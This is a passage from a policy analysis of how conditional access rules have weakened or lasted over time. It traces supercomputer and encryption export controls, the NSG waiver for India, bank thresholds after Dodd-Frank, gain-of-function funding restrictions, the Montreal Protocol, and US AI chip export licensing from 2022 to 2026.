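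The industry had little cause to complain about sales, since companies applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001 and Commerce approved 15 of them. The State Department defended the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by arguing that clustering had made control impossible. This was a better argument than one based on sales, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that clusters were less capable than single machines of the same rated speed, and 190,000 MTOPS was far above any cluster GAO had described in 2000.

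Foreign policy mattered most in the 1996 reform. During the Cold War, a Western committee called CoCom restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, and any member could block another's export. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, left each export decision to the exporting country's government. The Commerce Department described the old computer policy as "a relic of the Cold War".

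The administration also relied on a Stanford University study, which predicted that exports of computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for the prediction, and no government analysis of how China or Russia might use the faster machines. A companion report, also GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), found that American exporters knew of no tier 3 sales lost to foreign rivals. The Stanford study was right that control would become harder, since clusters soon made the limit easy to evade, but the government loosened the rule before it had evidence that it needed to.

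### Congress tightens the rule

After the 1996 reform, exporters themselves had to decide whether a tier 3 customer was civilian or military. Licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Then it emerged that 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. Investigators also found an American computer at a Chinese military research institute. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), President Clinton signed it in November 1997 despite twice threatening a veto.

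The act required exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials at several departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise that threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. Commerce also had to check every such computer after it arrived.

Through the notices, officials found buyers whom exporters had missed. From February 1998 to March 1999 companies gave notice of 938 sales, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that officials objected to 101. Commerce approved 16 of these, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which blocked those 79 sales unless the exporter applied again. Nine of the 101 involved customers that had previously received fast computers without a licence.

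The act produced about sixteen notices a week, a much larger workload than its supporters had expected. The Wisconsin Project, a group that opposes the spread of weapons technology, had used Commerce figures to predict two a week in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*.

Checks after shipment went much worse. In the first year, American companies exported 390 computers that Commerce had to check, and officials checked 104 of them, or 27%. They checked 1 of the 191 computers sent to China and 103 of the 199 sent elsewhere (just over half).

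China had allowed no checks before June 1998, so 105 machines could not be checked. Another 82 could not be checked because they had arrived without a Chinese certificate that the new arrangement required. Commerce didn't make exporters obtain this certificate until February 1999. Even completed checks had limited value, because inspectors could confirm a computer's location more easily than its use. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for machines that were by then too slow to need a licence.

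Commerce complained that the checks took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers became cheaper and faster. But it could not give GAO an example of a check not required by the act that it had missed for lack of staff. Its prediction that the checks would become impossible was still plausible, because more computers would exceed a fixed threshold each year.

### How the act lost its effect

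The six-month delay applied to the notice level, so the President could raise the civilian licence limit immediately. He did so in July 1999, weeks after a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese buyers were getting around the controls. According to the Federal Register (1999), the higher limit for military buyers took effect about six months later, along with the new notice level.

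Congress then weakened its own law. In October 1999 it tied the checks to the notice level, so whenever the President raised that level, Commerce had fewer computers to check. A year later Congress cut the notice period to 60 days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the licence limit to 85,000, and the notice level rose to match it that March. After that, the notice requirement no longer covered any sale that didn't already need a licence.

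Having to justify each increase did little to slow the process. For each one, the President had to describe foreign supply, every military use of the machines it released from control, and the effect on national security. GAO found the justification inadequate for every increase from 1999 to 2002. It reviewed the first in a November 1999 report and the January 2001 increase in *Export Controls* (2001). The President's report to Congress on the August 2000 increase discussed 22 of 172 known military uses. For the increase to 190,000, GAO found that machines at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Every increase still went ahead because GAO could criticise the reports but had no power to block the changes.

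The statute proved hard to repeal. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls but kept them because the act required them, and in May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. This fits the expectation that a statute will outlast a president's preferences. But while the statute stayed in force, it lost most of its strictness, because Congress had let the President change the performance threshold above which the controls applied.

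The act also kept MTOPS in use after it had become a poor measure of computer performance. Experts inside and outside government agreed on this by 2000, but Commerce said it could not drop the measure without a change in the law. In 2006 the government switched to a new formula (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006) and also removed the section of its export rules devoted to high-performance computers.

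Other countries also loosened their controls after the United States did. When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, the other Wassenaar members still used 28,000, and American diplomats feared that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach. The members adopted 190,000 that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) then applied that figure to US exports generally.

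### Encryption and the promise of key recovery

Encryption was harder to control than computers because anyone with a modem could send software abroad. Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption exports as weapons exports, but it readily allowed products with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Foreign customers wanted keys of at least 56 bits, which have at least 65,536 times as many possible values.

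The Clinton administration wanted police and intelligence agencies to be able to read encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones whose keys the government would hold. Almost nobody outside government bought one. Three years later the administration made a similar idea a condition of export. From the end of 1996, the Commerce Department applied it in these steps:

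1. A company submitted a plan and timetable for developing and selling products with key recovery, which would let authorities with legal permission obtain a user's key.
2. If Commerce approved the plan, the company could export 56-bit products without key recovery for six months.
3. Commerce would renew the permission every six months if the company kept to its timetable.
4. The permission would end after two years. From then on, a company would need key recovery to export 56-bit products easily. Products that had it could use keys of any length.

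Companies got the benefit immediately but could deliver most of what they had promised later. A firm that doubted the government would enforce the deadline could submit a plan, export for two years and wait, like the builders in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. IBM and others formed an alliance to develop key recovery, but foreign customers had little reason to pay for a product that might let the American government read their data. In May 1997 eleven prominent cryptographers and computer scientists warned that storing keys on this scale would be expensive and would attract thieves.

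The exceptions began that month, when the administration said companies could sell strong encryption to banks without key recovery. Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software written by a Russian company, which showed how an American firm might avoid the rules altogether. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University, working with staff from an American encryption seller, had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The count didn't measure how many customers those products had, but it made it hard to argue that American licences were keeping encryption away from anyone.

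Congress was at first divided over encryption exports. Representative Bob Goodlatte sponsored a bill to free most of them, but in September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee rewrote it to require key recovery inside the United States as well. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a new version of Goodlatte's bill, and Senator John McCain, who had backed key recovery in 1997, had introduced a bill to relax the export rules. Neither bill became law, but the administration could expect to lose control of the policy if it waited much longer.

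Cheaper computing weakened the government's offer to let companies export 56-bit encryption products in return for key recovery. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000, which showed that a small private group could break these products. In September Vice President Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products after a single review, with no recovery plan. The new rule came out on 31 December 1998, just as the old permission was due to expire.

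Stronger products still faced restrictions, but other governments gave the policy little support. Wassenaar members agreed common limits on encryption in December 1998 without favouring key recovery, and France abandoned its own system of deposited keys the next month. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code, holding that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the remaining limits, and the court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case.

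The rule of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, without key recovery. The key-recovery condition had lasted two years for 56-bit products and three for stronger ones. It probably ended mainly because of foreign competition and the weakness of 56-bit keys, while Congress and the courts made delay risky for the administration. The export rules stayed loose even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within days of the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a way for authorities to read encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks.

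### How AI chips compare

AI chips today resemble the supercomputers of 1992 more than the servers of 2002, because a handful of companies still dominate the supply. American companies also dominated the supply of fast computers, but they built later models from general-purpose processors that manufacturers sold by the tens of thousands each month. Encryption had no comparable bottleneck, since a competent programmer could write encryption software from published instructions.

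The computer controls suggest that concentration is less useful once ordinary products reach the limit. A single H100 performs about 350 times as many 64-bit operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed. Fixed limits on AI chips face the same problem, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card already exceeds the 4,800 TPP threshold. A self-adjusting threshold might avoid repeated fights over the number, but whoever defines the standard machine can still loosen the rule, as the administration did when it chose a 32-processor server.

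Clustering is less of a surprise now than it was under the 1990s controls, because US rules already count the combined power of a shipment. A buyer can still link chips that fall below the limit, but needs more chips, more electricity and better networking, so evasion costs more than it did for a laboratory connecting desktop computers in 2000.

Foreign substitutes threaten chip controls more than they threatened computer controls. In 1998 GAO judged that China, Russia and India could build only limited machines, and that Japan and Germany had export rules similar to America's. China now has a large electronics industry and a government determined to replace American chips. In one respect, encryption controls were more vulnerable to foreign substitutes than chip controls are, because programmers abroad could write encryption software without a factory, while Chinese chipmakers need advanced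 manufacturing equipment that the United States and other governments can withhold.

The security case for chip licences is probably stronger than the case for computer or encryption licences was. Fast computers helped with nuclear weapons design, but the Soviet Union had collapsed and many officials no longer saw a single great rival. Strong encryption frustrated the police but also protected banks from criminals. AI chips have obvious military uses, and the main security objection to controlling them is that controls may hasten the growth of Chinese suppliers. But a strong security case doesn't guarantee strict rules. The US loosened its limits on computer exports within weeks of the alarming Cox findings.

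Two cases can't show how often such conditions fail. They aren't independent, since the same administration dealt with overlapping groups of companies during one technology boom, and they are familiar partly because the government relaxed the limits. They can disprove a general claim, such as that a condition is safe once it is in a statute, and they show in detail how officials can make a rule ineffective without repealing it. The US has required licences for missile technology exports since the 1980s and still does, so American politics alone can't explain why it relaxed the limits on computers and encryption.

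## Case histories: nuclear supply, bank rules, risky biology and ozone

Governments have also attached conditions to nuclear trade, to running a large bank, to grants for dangerous virus research and to trade in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For each, it helps to know what access depended on, who bore the burden, what changed politically and what remained of the condition afterwards. The nuclear and bank conditions became weaker, the research condition lapsed and came back stricter, and the ozone treaty has mostly become stricter over almost forty years.

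### Nuclear supply: a waiver for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common guidelines and apply them through their own export laws. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors, so it could buy very little.

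The nuclear supply restrictions hurt India most. Its own mines produced too little uranium, and by 2008 many of its reactors were running well below capacity. Foreign reactor builders and uranium miners also lost a large customer.

The political change came from the United States, which had long been among the strictest suppliers. President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner and agreed in 2005 to seek an exception. According to Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, Congress passed an enabling law in December 2006, the two governments finished negotiating their agreement in July 2007, and the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008. The NSG then had to change its policy by consensus.

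In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) also lists commitments to match the group's export controls, continue a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons. India's plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, but not the other eight or its fast breeder programme. Suppliers had asked to have all of India's nuclear facilities inspected, but they settled for the ones India called civilian.

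Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected. They wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again, and to withhold the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which can also produce bomb material. RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported that a first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. On 5 September India repeated its promise not to test, and the next day all 45 members approved the waiver, which included neither of the objectors' main demands.

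WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming the six governments and called the waiver a violation of the NPT. The legal charge is doubtful, because the treaty requires safeguards only on what a supplier sells. But the treaty's members had endorsed the stricter condition in 1995, so granting the waiver did break a promise. The pressure matters more for durability, because a veto protects a condition only if some government is willing to anger a powerful ally by using it. Under the consensus rule, any one of the six could have blocked the waiver.

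For other countries, full safeguards remained the rule. Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India, and the United States refused. China nevertheless agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming they were covered by a deal made before it joined the NSG in 2004, and the other members could not stop it. China had already built reactors there under the old rules, so the India waiver may have made its decision easier without causing it. In 2011 the NSG tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing so that only NPT members would qualify. That took back part of what India thought it had won in 2008, when *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the end of "the technology denial regime".

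### Bank rules: a threshold five times higher

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under enhanced supervision. They had to undergo stress tests, hold more easily sold assets, and plan for their own orderly closure. Banks did not need a licence to grow past $50 billion, so these rules resembled the duties that the European Union attaches to AI models above a training-compute threshold.

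Mid-sized banks complained that they were paying for rules designed for Wall Street. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, when his bank had roughly $40 billion in assets and was growing. Republicans won control of Congress and the presidency in 2016, and in May 2018 President Trump signed a law that raised the threshold to $250 billion. Sixteen Democrats and one independent had joined Republicans in the Senate to pass it by 67 votes to 31. Inflation explains little of the increase, because adjusting for the roughly 15% rise in prices since 2010 would have put the threshold at about $58 billion.

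Congress let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) keep some standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019, the Fed used that discretion to write lighter rules for most of them. SVB benefited from both decisions. It had $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, so it passed the old threshold at about the time Congress removed it. By the end of 2021 it had $211 billion and was in the Fed's lightest category for large banks. Because the rules gave growing banks time to adjust, SVB's first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

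Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks later. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, listed the bank's own directors and managers first among the causes. His second and third conclusions were that supervisors had underestimated SVB's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little about those they found. His fourth conclusion, which divided people, was that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision by reducing standards" (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). He attributed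 this to how the Fed had carried out the 2018 law, and to pressure on supervisors to be less assertive.

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects that Barr's review blames the 2018 reform when inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises were the third main factor. Barr was hardly neutral, since he had helped design Dodd-Frank at the Treasury. But rates rose for every bank and most survived, so the rise doesn't explain why SVB was so exposed or why nobody made it change course.

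Fed staff estimated that under the pre-2019 liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to fix this or face questions months before the run. But no liquidity rule then in force would have covered customers trying to take out $142 billion in two days. An earlier stress test might not have helped either, because the Fed's main scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall. The higher threshold probably gave supervisors less time and fewer warning signs, but it is much harder to show that the old one would have saved the bank.

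American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reported that Barr argued for stronger rules for banks of SVB's size after the failure. The Fed proposed stricter capital rules for banks above $100 billion in July 2023, but had not completed them when Barr gave up the post in February 2025, after another change of president. The officials who wanted to restore the standards did not manage to do so while they were in charge, even after one of the largest bank failures in American history.

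### Risky biology: a pause that ended and came back

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Two teams caused alarm in 2011 by altering bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily.

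The burden of the pause fell on virologists, who were few but well placed to explain it to the agency that funded them. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in 2017 that the pause had affected 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten. That left 11 under the pause before it ended.

NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review system. An expert panel would weigh the risks and benefits of projects likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before the government funded them. The panel saw only projects that the funding agency sent to it, and it reviewed just a handful in its first five years.

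Covid-19 then turned a technical argument among virologists into a campaign issue, as many Republicans came to believe that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory that had received American money. The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told officials to write a replacement for the Biden policy within 120 days.

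Officials missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the policy, called the delay very disappointing (Reason, 2025), and some critics of the research feared that no meaningful restriction would follow. But the suspension stayed in force in the meantime, so delay favoured restriction, the opposite of its effect on the AI Diffusion Rule.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks or risks one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and serious harm to society could result. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can go ahead if an independent body first finds that it falls outside the ban. Researchers assess their own proposals, and each year the independent body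 may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban applies only to institutions that take federal life-science funding. Others are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy states that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), existing projects flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance, due within 120 days, and set up the review body, due within 90.

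Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and its attempt to cover risks that no list of organisms can anticipate. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could slow the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The policy rests on an executive order, so a later president could easily revoke it. Officials must also review it at least every four years, which gives both sides a regular chance to seek changes.

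### Ozone: a treaty that kept tightening

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In 2016, they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

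The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading the original controlled chemicals, including CFCs, with countries that had neither joined nor shown that they met the same limits. The ban covered imports from 1990 and exports from 1993. A country that stayed out would therefore find CFCs harder to obtain as more of its suppliers joined. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances that used CFCs, joined in 1992, probably in part for this reason. A similar ban on HFC trade with countries outside the 2016 Kigali Amendment starts in 2033.

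Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and objected to paying to repair it. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined the Montreal Protocol within two years. Developing countries also got longer deadlines. Leaving the treaty would now mean losing the fund's support. The fund also trained officials to run the import licensing that enforcement depends on.

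Much of the treaty's durability comes from a procedure called adjustment. Most treaties change only when each government ratifies an amendment, which takes years and leaves some countries behind. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can change the limits on chemicals already on its list like this:

1. A member proposes a change, usually after scientific and technical panels have reported.
2. The members try to reach consensus.
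3. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every member six months after the official notification, without ratification.

In 1987 the richer countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they used the treaty's adjustment procedure to move to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Members can also use the procedure to loosen a limit, as they did in 2018 to let richer countries keep servicing some old fire-fighting equipment with chemicals those countries were about to phase out. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, and according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 22 of the treaty's 198 members have yet to ratify the one on HFCs.

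Chemical companies bore the early costs, but they could sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Once companies had built factories for the substitutes, they wanted competitors held to the same phase-out, which is a clear case of policy feedback.

The fund looks less secure than the limits. Its budget fell 28%, from a record $965 million for 2024–2026 to $695 million for 2027–2029. About half of the new total is money carried over from earlier years, and the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion or more. KT Press also reports a gap between countries' declared emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, and the emissions scientists infer from the atmosphere.

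### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, was one of the treaty's hardest tests. Richer countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but they had agreed in 1997 that a member could ask for a critical-use exemption where no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, says environmental groups warned at the time that the economic test would allow wide use.

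At first they seemed to be right. By PAN North America's count, sixteen countries won exemptions for 16,050 tonnes in 2005, of which the United States had about 9,500, partly for Californian strawberry growers. (The figures in Down To Earth (2004) add up to just over 15,100 tonnes.) An observer in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that a powerful member had made the phase-out largely ineffective before it began.

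But the exemptions shrank. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists only one for 2025, which let Canada use 2.85 tonnes, less than 0.02% of the 2005 figure. Governments had to apply again for each period, a technical committee checked whether alternatives existed, and users had to account for their stocks. Growers meanwhile adopted other fumigants and methods, which made it harder to claim that nothing else would work.

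The exemption for treating goods with methyl bromide against pests, in quarantine or before shipment, did not shrink in the same way. It has no phase-out date, and members only have to report their use. They used about 8,000 tonnes for this in 2024, roughly half of the critical-use total for 2005. Because both exemptions cover the same chemical under the same treaty, the contrast suggests that an exemption is less dangerous if it expires unless somebody proves the need again. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some importing countries require the treatment and good substitutes are harder to find. Countries may have left this exemption open because they expected to keep needing it.

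### What separates ozone from the others

| Condition | Access depended on | Who bore the cost | Political change | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supply | Inspection of all nuclear material | India and its would-be suppliers | US sought a partnership with India | Full rule for most, partial inspection for India |
| Bank supervision | Meeting enhanced standards above $50 billion | Mid-sized banks | Republican victory in 2016, with some Democratic support | Full standards above $250 billion, lighter ones for some smaller banks |
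| Virus research | Federal funding pause, then review | Virologists | Covid-19 and a new president | A wider ban, limited to federal funding |
| Ozone | Joining the treaty or meeting its limits | Chemical makers and users | Many changes of government | Stricter limits, with some open-ended exemptions |

Falling costs may be the most important difference in the ozone case. Substitutes for CFCs got better and cheaper, so each new government found the treaty easier to keep than the last. Meanwhile, India's demand for uranium grew, and more banks approached the $50 billion threshold each year. In the toy model of repeal, the nuclear and bank conditions had rising costs, while the cost of the ozone limits fell for many users after the initial investment.

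A country that left the ozone treaty would also lose trade with the other members, and a developing country would lose its grants. By contrast, mid-sized American banks gained immediately from a higher threshold and gave up nothing for it. India had been outside the nuclear rule from the start, and exporters that wanted its business stood to gain from letting it in.

Trade penalties don't always persuade countries to join a treaty, however. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste also restricts trade with non-members, but the United States, which signed it in 1990, has never ratified it. Members may trade with outsiders under separate agreements, and the United States relies on one, so the penalty for staying out is small. A similar loophole could make exclusion from chip supplies a weak threat.

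The way each rule handled exceptions supports the same conclusion as the methyl bromide record. Neither India's waiver nor the new bank threshold had an end date, so opponents would have needed a new majority or consensus to reverse them. Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide expired automatically, so farmers who wanted more of the gas had to reopen the question, and by 2025 hardly any government would do that for them.

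Like the computer and encryption licences, these cases are familiar partly because of how they ended, so they can't show how often conditions last. Four cases are also too few to test several explanations at once. The ozone treaty had substitutes, trade penalties, grants and expiring exemptions together, so we can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A fair test would start from all the conditions that governments adopted in some period, including those nobody wrote about.

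Lasting conditions are also mostly harder to maintain on compute than on ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists can check a country's CFC emissions by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they detected a rise in one CFC that no country had reported and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. No comparable measurement can detect a training run from outside. A tonne of a given CFC destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, so a limit on it doesn't become outdated as a compute threshold does. And a government that gave up CFCs lost no military advantage to a rival that kept them. Nuclear supply is closer to compute in this respect, and the United States relaxed a condition on it partly to strengthen its position against China.

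## The record of US chip export licences, 2022 to 2026

US chip export licence rules target China directly, and the government has changed them at least eight times since introducing them in October 2022. President Biden's officials tightened them each time, while President Trump's have both tightened and loosened them. Within about five weeks in the spring of 2025, Trump's officials stopped one kind of chip sale to China and dropped a worldwide licensing scheme.

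### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to China. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that the controls also covered computers containing such chips. In a later statement, BIS said the controls aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

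The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on the processing-speed scale BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's H800, which it sold in China in 2023, had the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but needed no licence because Nvidia had slowed its connection to other chips.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new version dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density, so that buyers couldn't assemble the same power from many smaller chips. It also covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. Mondaq also reported that BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through third countries. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while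 those for most of the newly added countries faced a presumption of approval.

Nvidia then designed the H20. The revised rule had a second threshold at 2,400 TPP for chips of moderate density, and the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. But Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which TPP doesn't measure and which often matters more than raw speed when a company runs a finished model for its users.

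In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the component that feeds data to an AI processor. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS also extended its control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment to machines containing even one American chip, and told companies to presume that all foreign-made chipmaking equipment does. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In January 2025 its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* gave foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, new procedures for checking their customers.

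### The AI Diffusion Rule and the gap it left

The AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's last major chip rule, shifted the focus of export controls from which countries were dangerous to how much computing power each country should have. Eighteen allies could import chips without an individual licence. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval of licence applications up to a national cap. The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

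The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the rule that it was delaying compliance so that companies could study the new duties and comment on them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule during the delay. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement and issued it eighteen months later.

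Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

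### The H20: a halt, a reversal and a price

In April 2025 American officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the officials were worried about the chip's use in Chinese supercomputers, and that the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, so it restricted some of what the TPP limit had missed.

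In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected this to a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

The payment had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia reported at the end of August that the government had granted some licences but had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

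Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. Even if Nvidia had paid the US government 15% of that revenue, the payment would have been less than $8 million.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

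On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. It has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the decision as a way to strengthen national security.

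The rule that followed on 15 January replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, subject to the conditions on supply, testing and customer screening described earlier. It also limited memory bandwidth and required that the chip already be on sale in the United States. AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit existing products, as the government did in 2002 when it based the computer limit on 32-processor servers.

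The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting the chips for a site in China than for one in Malaysia, although American officials will probably find the site in China harder to inspect.

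Trump imposed the 25% charge as a tariff on imports, which can apply to Nvidia's chips because they are made mostly in Taiwan.

1. The exporter brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States, because the easier review covers only exports from there and an American laboratory must test samples.
2. The chips enter the country without being destined for American use, so the importer pays 25% of their value.
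3. The exporter sends them on to China under its licence.

Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the tariff's technical limits, which closely match the H200 and MI325X. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses. It also applies to covered chips that pass through the United States on their way to countries other than China. An import tariff avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15% share.

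### Approved in bulk, but not shipped

BIS usually keeps licensing records confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to release the figures for AI chips. Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked for. BIS had not necessarily refused the rest, since some applications may still have been pending.

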